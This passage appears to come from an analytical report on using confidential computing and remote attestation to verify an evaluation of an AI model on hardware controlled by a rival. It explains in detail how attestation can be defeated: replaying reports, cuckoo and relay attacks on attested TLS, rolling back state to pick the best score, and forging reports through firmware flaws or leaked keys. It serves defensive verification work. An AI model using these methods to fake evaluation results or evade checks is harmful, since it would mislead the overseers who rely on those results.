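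**A locked-down image** reduces what an attacker can change. The read-only disk with a hash tree, described earlier, brings all its files under the launch measurement. Gloria Z adds that a purpose-built image should contain only the kernel, a startup program and the application, with no shell, package manager or remote login. NVIDIA's container architecture uses a similarly stripped-down system. Someone who breaks in then finds few tools and cannot make lasting changes to the disk, but they can still change memory. An image for T also needs at least Linux, the NVIDIA driver and an inference engine, all of which are large.

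**A measured first program** can enforce a measured configuration. In the design of Tinfoil, the private AI company, the kernel command line commits to a configuration file, and the initial file system contains a program that runs first. The launch measurement covers both. The program enforces the file's requirements, checks the GPUs' attestation, and adds the outcome to the evidence that the hardware signs. For T, the file would list the answer length and every other setting.

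This makes the startup check much more complete, as long as a failed check stops the machine. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's check on private files could fail silently and that its GPU virtual machines did not verify the GPUs' reports. Meta fixed both problems. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the virtual machine now shuts down if the GPU check fails.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) applies the idea to software that arrives later. A measured agent quarantines each new component, inspects the connections the component requests, and records what it admits in a signed manifest. An admitted component can use only the permitted channels, but the agent does not restrict what it sends through them. For example, a component allowed to send out T's score could hide part of a question in the decimal places.

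Repeated attestation adds little. If the testing body asked for a report every ten minutes, it would get 48 over the eight hours. On an AMD machine without a virtual TPM, all 48 would contain the same launch digest. On TDX, they would show the registers changing, but a register accumulates its entries, so the last report covers all of them. The earlier reports would only let the testing body learn of a problem sooner, and it might then be able to withhold its remaining questions.

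Restarting the machine does more, because a new launch reloads the measured image and clears memory. If the testing body divided T into eight one-hour runs, an intruder who got in once would lose access at the next restart, though a rival with a reusable exploit could break in again after each one. T could also limit its running time by refusing to sign a score after, say, ten hours. To track the time, it could use an SEV-SNP counter that Meta's white paper describes, which the host cannot influence.

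**Control-flow attestation** is designed to measure a program as it runs. Extra instructions in the program record its jumps between pieces of code, and a verifier compares the record with the paths the program should be able to take. An attacker who diverts the program into unintended code then leaves evidence. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) lists five ways an attacker who controls the application could try to falsify this record, including modifying it directly, abusing system calls, and using signals to skip the extra instructions. Its defence keeps the recording code and its data in a protected memory domain that the application cannot write to.

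This research is promising, but it is a long way from covering T. The paper deals with applications on Arm processors, not GPU work. A program with 40 independent two-way branches has about a trillion possible paths, so a verifier needs a compact description of which ones are legitimate. A Python interpreter's path also depends on the script it runs. An attacker can also overwrite the score in memory without diverting the program, and checking the path would not detect this.

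### Static proofs and training runs

The gap should matter more for a training run that lasts weeks than for a test that lasts a day. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model on their own data and a central party combines their updates. Earlier systems put each party's software in an enclave and checked its attestation at the start. Guo and colleagues call this a static proof and say it is hard to relate to claims about the finished model. A hospital might promise to remove personal details from its records before every round and then skip the step in round 12. A measurement from before round 1 would probably not reveal this. Static proofs also usually omit the datasets, which may not be available when the software starts.

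They propose a signed record for each step instead. Each signed record links the hash of the input data, the code that processed it and the hash of the output. Because the output of one step is the input of the next, an auditor can join the records into a graph and check that no step is missing. With 20 hospitals, 50 rounds and three steps per round, the auditor would have 3,000 records, plus those for combining the updates. The prototype reduced training speed by less than 12 per cent. The full design needs changes to the chip maker's proprietary firmware, so the team built a version with slightly weaker guarantees, using the virtual TPM feature on AMD's chips.

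Their objection is right about the systems they describe, but it does not rule out all static proofs. Suppose the measured code always removes personal details, has no setting that turns this off, and signs a hash of the data it used. The hospital can then skip round 12 only by exploiting a bug or by changing the code, which changes the measurement. In this case, a static proof and a bound output together support the claim. They are not enough when the hospital controls the order of the steps from outside the enclave, or when nobody hashes the data. A record for each step also leaves a small gap between the measurement of that step's code and its output. A hash identifies a dataset but does not show that it contains what the hospital says it does.

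By this standard, the exchange over T and M needs a correction. The final hash covers the score and the model but not the questions. Anyone who has the virtual machine's public key can encrypt data for it. If the second nonce travels unencrypted, the rival could intercept the testing body's message and send easier questions with the same nonce. The remedy is to include the questions:

h = SHA-256(score ‖ model hash ‖ hash of the questions)

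The testing body knows its own questions, so it can recompute this value and would notice the substitution.

### From 09:00 to 17:00

Suppose the two sides adopt most of these measures on a TDX machine. The image is read-only and has no shell, the launch measurement covers every setting, and T extends a register with the hashes of the weights and questions. At 17:00 the register has exactly the expected value. The testing body can conclude that nobody loaded another program by any route that the image measures. On an AMD machine without a virtual TPM, the final report would show the same launch digest as at 09:00, so the testing body would have to study the image and work out which routes exist to reach that conclusion.

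On either machine, a rival with a working exploit could still change the score in memory and obtain a valid report. An exploit that takes a few seconds would work just as well during a ten-minute test as during the eight hours. The rival also agreed to the image in advance, so it has a copy and could have spent months looking for bugs on its own machines. The testing body can make that search harder by keeping the image small and applying the latest security patches shortly before the test. Even then, it can't be more confident in the score than it is that the rival has not found a usable bug in the image.

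## Is the report fresh, and does it come from the right machine?

The final report in the exchange over T and M contains the testing body's second nonce. Without it, the rival could run T honestly on Monday, keep the report, alter the machine on Tuesday, and send Monday's report to anyone who asked. The signatures and measurements would all pass. To rule out this kind of replay, a verifier must find something in the report that nobody could have put there before a certain time.

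RFC 9334 describes three ways to show that a report is fresh. One is a nonce, as in the exchange over T and M, which shows that the signature was made after the verifier sent the nonce. This assumes that nobody can predict the nonce and that the verifier never accepts it twice. The attester needs no clock, but the verifier has to start a new exchange for every report, which does not suit a report that thousands of people will read in a public log.

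A timestamp suits a published report. The processors' reports have no field for the time, so software in the enclave has to write it into the report's 64 bytes of user-supplied data. The verifier then assumes that the attester's clock is right and that no adversary can set it. This is a problem for an enclave, because a virtual machine usually gets the time from its host or over a network that the host controls. An adversary could set the clock eight hours ahead at 09:00, collect a report dated 17:00, and alter the machine before presenting the report.

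With epoch identifiers, a separate party sends everyone a new value at intervals, and the attester includes the latest one in its report. If the value changes every ten minutes, a report with the current value is at most ten minutes old. The IETF's draft *Epoch Markers* (2026) calls the issuing system the Epoch Bell and notes that recipients need no clock of their own. They do need the bell to issue unpredictable values on time and the network to deliver them promptly, since an attacker who delays a new value to the verifier can pass off an old report. The parties to a treaty with many inspectors might prefer one bell to thousands of nonces, but they would have to agree on who operates it.

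All three methods show when the report was signed, but not when the measurement was taken. For example, if an enclave on an AMD chip launched at 09:00 and the testing body asks for a report at 17:00, the measurement in that report is still the launch digest from 09:00. A nonce also doesn't show that the verifier's own list of withdrawn keys is up to date.

### The cuckoo attack

A fresh report can still come from the wrong machine. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Parno described this problem, which he named the cuckoo attack, for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores a PC's measurements and signs them on request. In his example, Alice uses a small device that she trusts to check whether the PC in front of her is safe to use. The device sends the PC a challenge, but malware on the PC forwards it to a second computer, owned by the attacker, that has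 a genuine TPM and the right software. The device accepts the second computer's answer, and Alice types her secrets into the infected PC.

The attack works because the manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which one. Parno modeled the problem in predicate logic with six axioms, one of which is that a TPM is on a given computer if that computer claims it is. In Alice's situation, the axioms imply both that her PC is trusted and that it is not. Parno traced the contradiction to the axiom about the TPM's location, because the only source for that claim is the computer under suspicion.

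Cutting the PC off from the network does not help. The attacker has physical possession of the second TPM, so he can extract its key in advance and give it to the malware, which can then imitate the TPM without a connection. Timing the answers does not help either, because TPMs of that period took half a second or more to sign, with wide variation. A signal at the speed of light can circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computes one signature.

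Parno concluded that Alice needs a link to the TPM that does not depend on the PC's software. This could be a dedicated port wired to the chip, or a label on the case that shows a hash of the TPM's identity and that she could photograph with her phone. He was not entirely satisfied with any of the options that existing hardware allowed. On a public kiosk, for instance, someone could stick a new label over the old one.

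The exchange over T and M already resists the simplest form of the attack. The rival can forward a report from any genuine enclave, but the report contains the hash of a public key. The testing body encrypts its questions for that key, so the machine in the middle can only pass on data it cannot read. This protection fails if the private key leaves the enclave, and it does not determine which enclave answers. Recent work on secure web connections has examined both gaps.

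### Attested TLS

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with a handshake. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ, the server picks a secret number y and sends gʸ, and both compute the shared secret gˣʸ. The arithmetic takes remainders on division by a large prime, so it is impractical for an eavesdropper to recover x or y from gˣ and gʸ. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so the client also learns what software the server is running. The server can create the report before, during or after the handshake.

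*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two such protocols with ProVerif, a tool that checks a mathematical model of a protocol against an attacker who controls the network but, by default, cannot break the cryptography. One was Intel's RA-TLS, which creates the report before the handshake, and the other was a draft IETF extension that creates it during the handshake. Both send the report in place of the server's usual certificate and sign the handshake with a temporary key, so the client never verifies the server's long-term identity.

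An attacker can therefore redirect a connection to any server anywhere that runs the same software in an enclave, which the researchers call diversion. If the attacker has compromised one such enclave, they could use it against every connection that relies on these protocols. Reports created before the handshake also don't prove freshness for each session, as Sardar (2025) pointed out to an IETF working group.

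The follow-up, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, started from a model in which diversion no longer worked and looked for relay attacks on reports created during the handshake. The model covered TLS 1.3, the current version, with the server as the attester. It also considered an attacker who obtains the enclave's temporary private key. The property they tested, for every report e and all secrets a and b, was:

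client accepts e in a session with secret a, and server issues e in a session with secret b ⇒ a = b

If a report isn't tied to the session's secret, an attacker can sit between the client and the enclave without being detected. Suppose they run a Diffie-Hellman exchange with g = 5 and the prime 23. The client picks 3 and sends 10 (5³ mod 23), the enclave picks 6 and sends 8, and without an attacker both compute the secret 6. An attacker between them picks 4 and sends 4 to each side. The client now computes 18 and the enclave 2, and the attacker can compute both. A report that contains only the client's nonce looks equally valid in both sessions. If the report also contained a hash of the enclave's session secret, that would be the hash of 2, and the client, whose secret is 18, would reject it.

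They tested this property at three levels: the shared secret, the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the client's application data. Binding at a later level implies binding at the earlier ones. They then tried seven ways of filling the report's free field. Four used a single value: the nonce that TLS itself sends, a separate nonce for attestation, a value that both sides compute from the client's opening message (the "early exporter"), or the server's public key. Three combined the attestation nonce with the early exporter, the public key, or both.

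In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a summary for the IETF's TLS mailing list, Sardar (2026) reported that none of the seven reached even the first level. Some of the failures are more serious than others. Where the field contains only the TLS nonce, the attacker just passes the nonce to a genuine enclave and passes the report back. Where it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key.

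Most of the affected products belong to the second group. The newest version of the team's Internet-Draft, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, is from September 2026. An Internet-Draft is a working document that the IETF has not endorsed. Together with the earlier summary, it gives this picture:

| Implementation | What the report covers | Position in September 2026 |
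|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Nonce and public key | Advisories in March and August |
| Contrast, by Edgeless Systems | Nonce and public key | Advisories in July and August; still vulnerable, according to the draft |
| Meta's private AI service | At first the TLS nonce alone; nonce and public key in the updated specification | Still vulnerable, according to the draft |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype | Nonce and public key | Archived in July |
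| Privasys | Evidence not bound to the TLS session | Moved to attestation after the handshake |

The Trail of Bits audit of Meta's service did not find the relay attack. One of the auditors told Sardar that the review did not use formal methods.

The public vulnerability catalogue lists the flaw in Cocos AI as CVE-2026-33697, with a high severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to the entry, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), an attacker must first extract the temporary key, for example through physical access or a side-channel attack, and could then impersonate the attested service and receive data that the client meant only for it. There was no patch when the entry appeared in March 2026, and an assessment added the next day recorded no known exploitation.

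Sardar and colleagues list 14 published advisories, but these cover fewer than 14 separate flaws because three record the same Cocos AI flaw, in the vendor's advisory and in the international and European catalogues. At least two of the entries rated critical seem to concern other mistakes. In one, Cocos AI's software could accept an AMD report whose free field was empty, a coding error that no choice of binding would fix. In another, a tool from Edgeless Systems generated policies that missed some substitutions of software images.

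They also compare the 7.5 with published scores of 5.9 or less for several hardware attacks, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an attacker might well need a hardware attack of that kind to get the temporary key.

### Replies and remedies

In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina replied for Cocos AI. They accepted that nothing tied their report to the TLS session, but argued that the protocol is secure as long as the private key stays in the enclave. They also conceded that a careful design should not rely entirely on one assumption. They planned to change the message in which the server signs the handshake so that it covers the report, which would reach the second level. As a longer-term option, they planned to study attestation after the handshake.

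Sardar and his co-authors recommend attesting after the handshake. By then, the client and the enclave can derive the same value from the session's secrets, and the enclave includes this value in its report. An attacker in the middle has two sessions with different values, so a report from one does not match the other. The client must wait for the report before sending anything sensitive, which adds a round trip. Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach in April, though the formal analysis was still under way (*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, 2026).

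Sardar is a co-author of the IETF proposal for attesting this way, so he has a stake in the outcome. He previously preferred attestation during the handshake, arguing in a 2024 conference abstract that attesting afterwards was slow. The criticised IETF extension was withdrawn in July 2026. Its successor changes what the field contains and adds a later round of attestation. Sardar and colleagues object that the new field still contains no shared secret, and that if the later round is sufficient, the earlier one only adds complexity.

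Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol and left the hardware and remote attestation intact. He is a vice-president at Anjuna, which sells the alternative he recommends. That method attests each enclave first, releases a shared secret only to those that pass, and builds the connection from that secret.

He is right that the relay attack does not forge a signature or defeat a measurement, but his claim that diversion then becomes impossible goes too far. An attacker who owns a genuine chip can start the approved software on it, pass attestation, receive the secret, and then try to extract it physically. The secret also has to reach the enclave over some channel, which needs its own binding.

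Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two attacks in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. In the first, the attacker copies the secret state that a report attests to and uses it on an ordinary machine. In the second, the attacker has a working enclave that the client's policy accepts, so they don't need to copy anything. In both, the attacker also has whatever credential the client requires of the service.

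The proposed remedy, TLSLatch, attests the server's share of the key exchange for the current session and holds back the client's outgoing data until the check succeeds. Existing applications need no changes. In the paper's tests, on a server with Hygon's confidential virtual machines, small requests took 57 to 66 per cent less time than with a nested encrypted tunnel. Binding the attestation to the session makes copied state useless for later connections, but an attacker with their own accepted enclave can still attest a fresh session in the usual way.

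T and M have less reason than a cloud customer to assume that keys stay in the enclave, because the rival owns the server and can open the case. If the rival extracted the virtual machine's private key, it would learn the questions and could train later models on them. That key alone would not let it change the score, because the chip signs the final report only when software inside the enclave requests it. To forge a score from outside the enclave, the rival would need the chip's own signing key.

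### Where the machine is and who controls it

A processor can measure the software it loads, but not where it is or who owns it. The evidence does usually identify the chip. AMD's report has a field for the chip's identifier, and Intel's certificate contains one for the platform. A verifier can use these identifiers to tell two machines apart or recognise one it has seen before, but can't learn an unfamiliar chip's location or owner from them.

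Location became more important in 2025, when researchers published practical attacks, such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that work by inserting a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that, until chip makers change how processors encrypt memory, checking which organisation manages a machine is an indirect but effective defence, because a guarded site keeps attackers away from the hardware. An attacker would try to get around it by presenting a machine of its own as one from the guarded site. He compares several ways for someone to vouch for a machine:

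| Scheme | Who vouches, and how | Limitation, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key | AMD issues a signing key to a registered cloud provider | AMD chips only, and in principle only for cloud providers |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs the platform's identifier | Intel chips only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The provider certifies a TPM that it links to the enclave | The TPM adds its own weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per report |
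| Proof of Cloud | An alliance records each chip and its location in a shared register | Costly checks, such as members witnessing the machine in person, and a majority vote for each addition |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation signs the chip's identifier with its own key | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

Sakurai designed the last himself, and he works for Acompany, the firm that published it. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. The organisation can withdraw its signature when it sells a machine, but a verifier will learn of this only if the organisation does so and the verifier fetches the updated list.

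These schemes all rely on a statement from someone the verifier already trusts, which was one of the routes Parno proposed. His other route, a port wired to the chip, needs a user at the machine. In the exchange over T and M, the rival owns the machine, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. An endorsement from the rival would show only that the rival claims to own the machine.

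The testing body would need a neutral party to vouch for the machine. T could run in a third party's data centre, or inspectors could visit the rival's server once, record the identifiers of its processor and GPU, and seal the case. A later report with those identifiers would identify a machine that inspectors had examined, as long as the seal held. Participants in the IETF discussion also asked how a verifier would obtain the legitimate identifiers.

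### Restored and copied state

The right machine can also send a fresh report while working from old data. An enclave's memory is lost when the enclave stops, so software that must keep data writes it, encrypted, to a disk that the host controls. Encryption with an integrity check stops the host from reading or editing the file, but the host can still replace it with an earlier copy, which is also correctly encrypted. This is called a rollback. It does not change the launch measurement, and the next report still has a new nonce.

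The eight one-hour runs proposed earlier as a defence against intruders would create this problem, because T would have to carry its partial results across each restart. If T kept them on the rival's disk, the rival could restore the files from before the test and run it again. When the software samples M's answers at random, they vary from run to run. If T's score averages 71 with a standard deviation of 3, the best of ten attempts averages about 76, and the rival could send the testing body only that score, with one valid report.

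The remedy is to keep the record of the run where the rival cannot alter it. At each restart, the virtual machine can create a new key that never leaves encrypted memory. The testing body can then check the new report, encrypt that hour's questions to that key, and receive each partial score immediately. Repeating the fifth hour would require a second request for its questions, which the testing body would notice. The testing body must also refuse to send the same questions twice within a run. A counter in a virtual TPM is a weaker safeguard, because it is software state that a restart may reset.

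Two virtual machines that resume from the same saved state of a random-number generator can generate the same "new" private key. Sardar and colleagues point out that, since the chip signs whatever 64 bytes it receives, a valid report does not show that the enclave's private key was random or that no other enclave has it.

In some AMD Zen 5 processors, certain forms of a hardware instruction could return poorly random values while signalling success (CVE-2025-62626). The source that cites this flaw does not claim that it broke any particular attested TLS product. The testing body can reduce the risk by requiring an image that stores no random seed on disk, draws new randomness from more than one source at every start, and has no function for saving and resuming a running machine.

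## What happens to the proof when firmware is updated or a key is withdrawn?

A valid report supports a conclusion about T and M only if the chip's firmware measures correctly and reports what it measured. Vendors keep finding bugs in this firmware. Intel says a platform commonly receives one or more updates to its trusted computing base (everything that must be sound for the protection to hold) during its service life.

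If a bug lets the host replace the measurement in a report, the chip signs the false measurement with its genuine key, and all of the testing body's checks pass. Once the vendor fixes the bug, the testing body needs to tell repaired machines from unrepaired ones. A version number in the report is not enough by itself, because faulty firmware might misstate its version. AMD and Intel therefore tie the signing key, or the certificate behind it, to the version.

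### AMD's versioned keys

SEV and SEV-ES, the predecessors of AMD's SEV-SNP, had no such tie. They identified each chip by a static key that AMD could not revoke, according to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021). *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) describes using firmware bugs to extract private keys that the protection depended on. AMD fixed the bugs, but anyone who had already extracted a static key could still use it to impersonate a repaired machine. The paper concludes that software fixes are insufficient and proposes a change to the design.

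For SEV-SNP, AMD introduced the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key. The chip computes it from a secret in the hardware and the version numbers of its firmware, and each version has its own certificate. A chain of hashes is a simple way to get the property that this design needs:

seed for version v = H(seed for version v + 1)

Firmware at version 5 holds the seed for version 5 and can compute the seeds for earlier versions by hashing. Firmware at version 4 cannot compute the version 5 seed, because nobody knows how to reverse the hash. If a bug in version 4 leaks its seed, an attacker can forge reports for version 4 and below for as long as verifiers accept those versions, but a verifier that requires version 5 will reject the forgeries.

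SEV-SNP also lets the host make the chip report a lower version than it is running, so that an operator can install a fix before its customers are ready for the new certificates. An old version number may therefore come from an updated machine. A new version number is better evidence of what the machine is running, because old firmware cannot compute the newer key.

This reasoning fails if someone obtains the secret at the top of the chain. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC 7003 processors with a software-only attack that began from old firmware, then used the seed to forge reports. They informed AMD in January and April 2026. Whoever holds a chip's root seed should be able to compute its key for any version, so raising the minimum version no longer helps. The testing body would have good reason to refuse a processor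 of that series.

### A recovery on an Intel server

Intel calls its procedure a trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. Suppose the rival's server runs TDX and Intel releases a fix on 1 March.

1. Intel publishes the repaired component, such as new microcode or a new TDX module, and defines a new minimum set of versions for that type of processor.
2. The server maker builds a BIOS update if the fix needs one, and the rival installs it and restarts the machine.
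3. The rival fetches a new certificate from Intel for the platform certification key, which now corresponds to the new versions.
4. The testing body downloads Intel's current signed data on which versions count as up to date.
5. At the next report, the testing body compares the versions with this data and gets a status for the platform.

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* says that all the relevant parties must deploy the updates, and missing any step can make an honest operator fail the check. Intel's support article *Encountered Error* covers machines that still count as out of date after a recovery. It recommends installing the server maker's latest BIOS and resetting one BIOS setting.

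The main status values are:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has every fix that the data requires |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The platform has the fixes, but the enclave's own software may need extra protection |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The platform has the fixes, but its settings may need a change |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a fix |
| Revoked | Intel no longer considers this set of versions trustworthy |

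An out-of-date machine still signs valid reports. The signature, certificates and measurements can all be correct, so the testing body can detect the problem only from the status. Verification software can be set to accept a status of OutOfDate, which is convenient during development but dangerous in a real test.

The status also depends on which data the verifier requests. Unless the verifier asks otherwise, Intel supplies the older data until 12 months after a recovery event. Suppose a second event follows the one in March, on 1 September, and the rival has installed neither fix. On 1 October, the same report from the same server could get different verdicts:

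| Verifier's request | Data it receives | Status of the server |
|---|---|---|
| Default ("standard") | From before the March event | UpToDate |
| "early" | From the September event | OutOfDate |
| The number of the March event | From the March event | OutOfDate |

Intel says grace periods give its users time to update before it declares their machines out of date. This is reasonable for a cloud customer who would otherwise lose service on the day of an announcement. But by default, the testing body would accept a machine with a publicly known flaw for up to a year, so it should request the "early" data.

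An operator can also create a grace period with a cache, a local copy of Intel's data. In the sequence Intel describes, the operator downloads the data, updates the machines as time allows, fetches the new certificates, and then refreshes the data. Any verifier that uses the cache checks machines against the old versions until the data is refreshed or expires. This suits a company that checks its own servers, but for T, the rival would be choosing how long its own machine counted as current. Intel signs the data, so the rival couldn't alter it, but it could keep serving the old copy. The testing body should get its data directly from Intel.

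Intel has acknowledged that its checking library may omit advisories about the TDX module from the list of security advisories that accompanies a status, though the status itself remains accurate. A verifier with the policy "accept unless advisory X appears" could therefore accept a machine the policy was meant to reject.

### GPU certificates and new reference values

For a GPU, the verifier checks the certificate chains of the GPU's report, the driver manifest and the video BIOS manifest. It uses a protocol called OCSP to ask an online service whether any certificate in each chain has been revoked, and adds a nonce to make sure the answer is current. NVIDIA's current list of claims records the answer for each chain (good, revoked or unknown), whether the nonce matched, and the reason for any revocation. The previous version reported much of this as a single true or false. A certificate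 revoked for the reason "CERT_HOLD" also triggers a warning. In the certificate standard, a hold is a suspension that the issuer may later lift, so the testing body would have to decide whether to postpone T or reject the GPU.

A GPU on old firmware still passes attestation because the verifier compares it with the manifests for that firmware. It stops passing only when NVIDIA revokes a certificate behind those manifests or the verifier sets its own minimum version.

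Updates also change the reference values that verifiers need. A new TDX module changes the MRSEAM field in Intel's report. New GPU firmware comes with new manifests. On AMD's processors, an update to the secure processor's firmware raises a version number but doesn't change the launch digest, because the digest covers only the virtual machine. If the testing body and the rival patch the Linux kernel in their agreed image, the image's hash changes on both Intel and AMD processors, and everyone who checks reports needs the new value from a source they trust.

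If the image, the TDX module and the two GPU manifests each change four times a year, the testing body has 16 changes a year to manage. If it accepts both the old and new value of all four during a changeover, it accepts 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and it may have tested only a few of them. A list with a start and end date for each value keeps this manageable. The testing body should keep expired entries, since nobody can interpret an old report without them.

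### Offline verifiers and deadlines

A treaty secretariat might want to check reports on computers with no internet connection, so that nobody can tamper with its results. An offline verifier can check signatures against stored certificates, but it cannot detect that a key was withdrawn after its last download. The expiry date on Intel's data limits how long this gap can last, provided the verifier enforces it. NVIDIA's check with a nonce needs a live response, so an offline verifier would have to rely on an earlier one.

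If an official carries new data into the laboratory every 30 days, a key's withdrawal can go unnoticed for up to 30 days. The secretariat can reduce the harm by checking each report when it arrives and again, with new data, before anyone acts on the score.

Someone also has to decide when an old version stops being acceptable, and the vendor may decide for reasons that have little to do with whether a given machine is sound. Once Intel's baseline servicing period for a processor ends, Intel may offer further updates for a fee. At a later date, it stops assessing the product for vulnerabilities. Intel says that from the next recovery event after that date, its newest data gives the platform no positive status. A rival's server could therefore fail the check even if no one has found a new flaw in it.

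The verifier can be stricter or more lenient than the vendor. For a single run of T, the testing body can require the newest firmware and postpone the test until the rival has installed it. A verifier continuously monitoring thousands of machines under an agreement could not do that. Without a grace period, it would accuse operators still waiting for a BIOS update from their server maker. A grace period of a year, however, would let a cheating operator exploit a published flaw for most of that time. The parties would have to agree in advance on the length of the grace period and on whether a vendor based in one party's country may declare the other's machines out of date.

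### Fabricked: what was a report worth in the meantime?

A flaw called Fabricked, listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-54510, shows how long such a recovery can take. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found that a host in control of a server's software and firmware could break SEV-SNP's protection without physical access. It could read and change the memory of a confidential virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. The dates come from their paper and from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026):

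| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to AMD |
| 14 August 2025 | AMD acknowledges it |
| 26 November 2025 | AMD releases the fix for EPYC 9005 processors |
| 2 December 2025 | Fix for EPYC 7003 |
| 15 December 2025 | Fix for EPYC 8004 and 9004 |
| 14 April 2026 | AMD publishes its notice, with the minimum version for each series |

The first fix came 115 days after the report to AMD, and the notice came 139 days after that. Server makers had to turn AMD's releases into BIOS updates, and owners then had to install them. Some embedded versions of the processors got fixes in January and February 2026, and one series still had no fix when the notice appeared.

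AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, or medium, so a verifier that acted only on high scores would have skipped it. According to the notice, the flaw affects some products based on Zen 5, the latest AMD server design listed. However, the notice's table also includes fixes and minimum versions for older series, so the testing body should go by the table.

Suppose T ran on an EPYC 9005 server on 1 October 2025. No fix existed then, and the testing body could not have told a forged report from a genuine one. If T had run on 1 February 2026 instead, the report would have shown whether the server had the fix, because the repaired firmware has a security version of at least 5. But AMD had not yet published that number, so the testing body could have protected itself only by requiring the newest firmware, without knowing why it mattered.

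After 14 April, the testing body could check the version in the February report it had on file. If the version was 5 or higher and the chip's seeds had not leaked, Fabricked did not affect the report. If it was 4, the February report is in the same position as the October one.

How much the October report was worth depends on whether the rival knew of the flaw. Suppose the testing body had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the rival would fake the score if it could. An honest rival always sends a valid report, while a cheating one can do so only if it knows a flaw of this kind, which has probability q. Once a valid report arrives, the chance that the rival cheated is

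0.2q ÷ (0.2q + 0.8)

If q is 1 per cent, the chance falls from 20 per cent to about 0.25 per cent, so the report is strong evidence. If q is 50 per cent, the chance falls only to 11 per cent. If the rival certainly knew, the chance stays at 20 per cent and the report provides no evidence. For an unrepaired machine, q rose sharply once the paper was public. For October 2025, nobody outside the rival's organisation can know q, but it would be higher for a state with a large security service than for a small company.

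Cloud providers also learn of flaws before their customers do, which makes this worse. Schlüter and colleagues note that the providers, "who may be the attackers", have to be told first because they install the fixes. The researchers told only AMD and left it to coordinate the rest. The rival, which is in the provider's position here, receives the firmware update first, and its engineers could compare it with the old version to find out what AMD had repaired.

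Fixing Fabricked did not end the risk of forged reports. In November 2026, an ETH Zurich team that included some of the Fabricked researchers published Mior, a separate flaw that also lets a malicious host forge reports, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Like Fabricked, Mior needs no tampering with the hardware, according to the team's own page, XCA's *Mior* (2026). AMD's firmware fix is dated 12 August, and AMD planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. The team demonstrated the attack on one Zen 5 processor and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected.

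A report from the summer of 2026 could therefore meet AMD's minimum for Fabricked and still be open to forgery through Mior. With RMPocalypse, made public in October 2025, researchers had in just over a year published three flaws in how SEV-SNP starts up. The testing body would be prudent to assume there is a fourth.

### One leaked key

New firmware may not help if an attacker has extracted a signing key from the chip. The 2025 TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from real servers that Intel's checks rated UpToDate. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) forged reports on Intel TDX by exploiting a hardware weakness that no simple software patch can remove, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

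Intel and AMD replied in both cases that attacks requiring physical access are outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. SecurityWeek reported the reply to TEE.fail, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for that attack. AMD does sometimes fix flaws that require physical access, though. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for one, and a bit that shows whether a platform has them.

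The vendors' position may be acceptable to a customer who rents a server from a large cloud provider, since few people can get near the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the provider, and they list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to gain access. The rival already has access because T runs in its own building.

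Anyone with a signing key can forge a report without running an enclave, and the forgery passes every check. If the testing body accepts reports from any genuine chip, a key from any server works as well as one from the rival's own machine. A single leaked key therefore makes all the reports that the verifier treats as interchangeable less trustworthy.

Suppose each of 10,000 acceptable chips has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of having lost its key. The chance that at least one has is

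1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A verifier that accepts only the one chip that inspectors have recorded and sealed needs to worry only about attacks on that chip, though it is the chip the rival has most reason to attack. AMD's provider keys are harder to restrict to one chip, because a provider key does not identify a chip, and withdrawing one would affect every machine that uses it.

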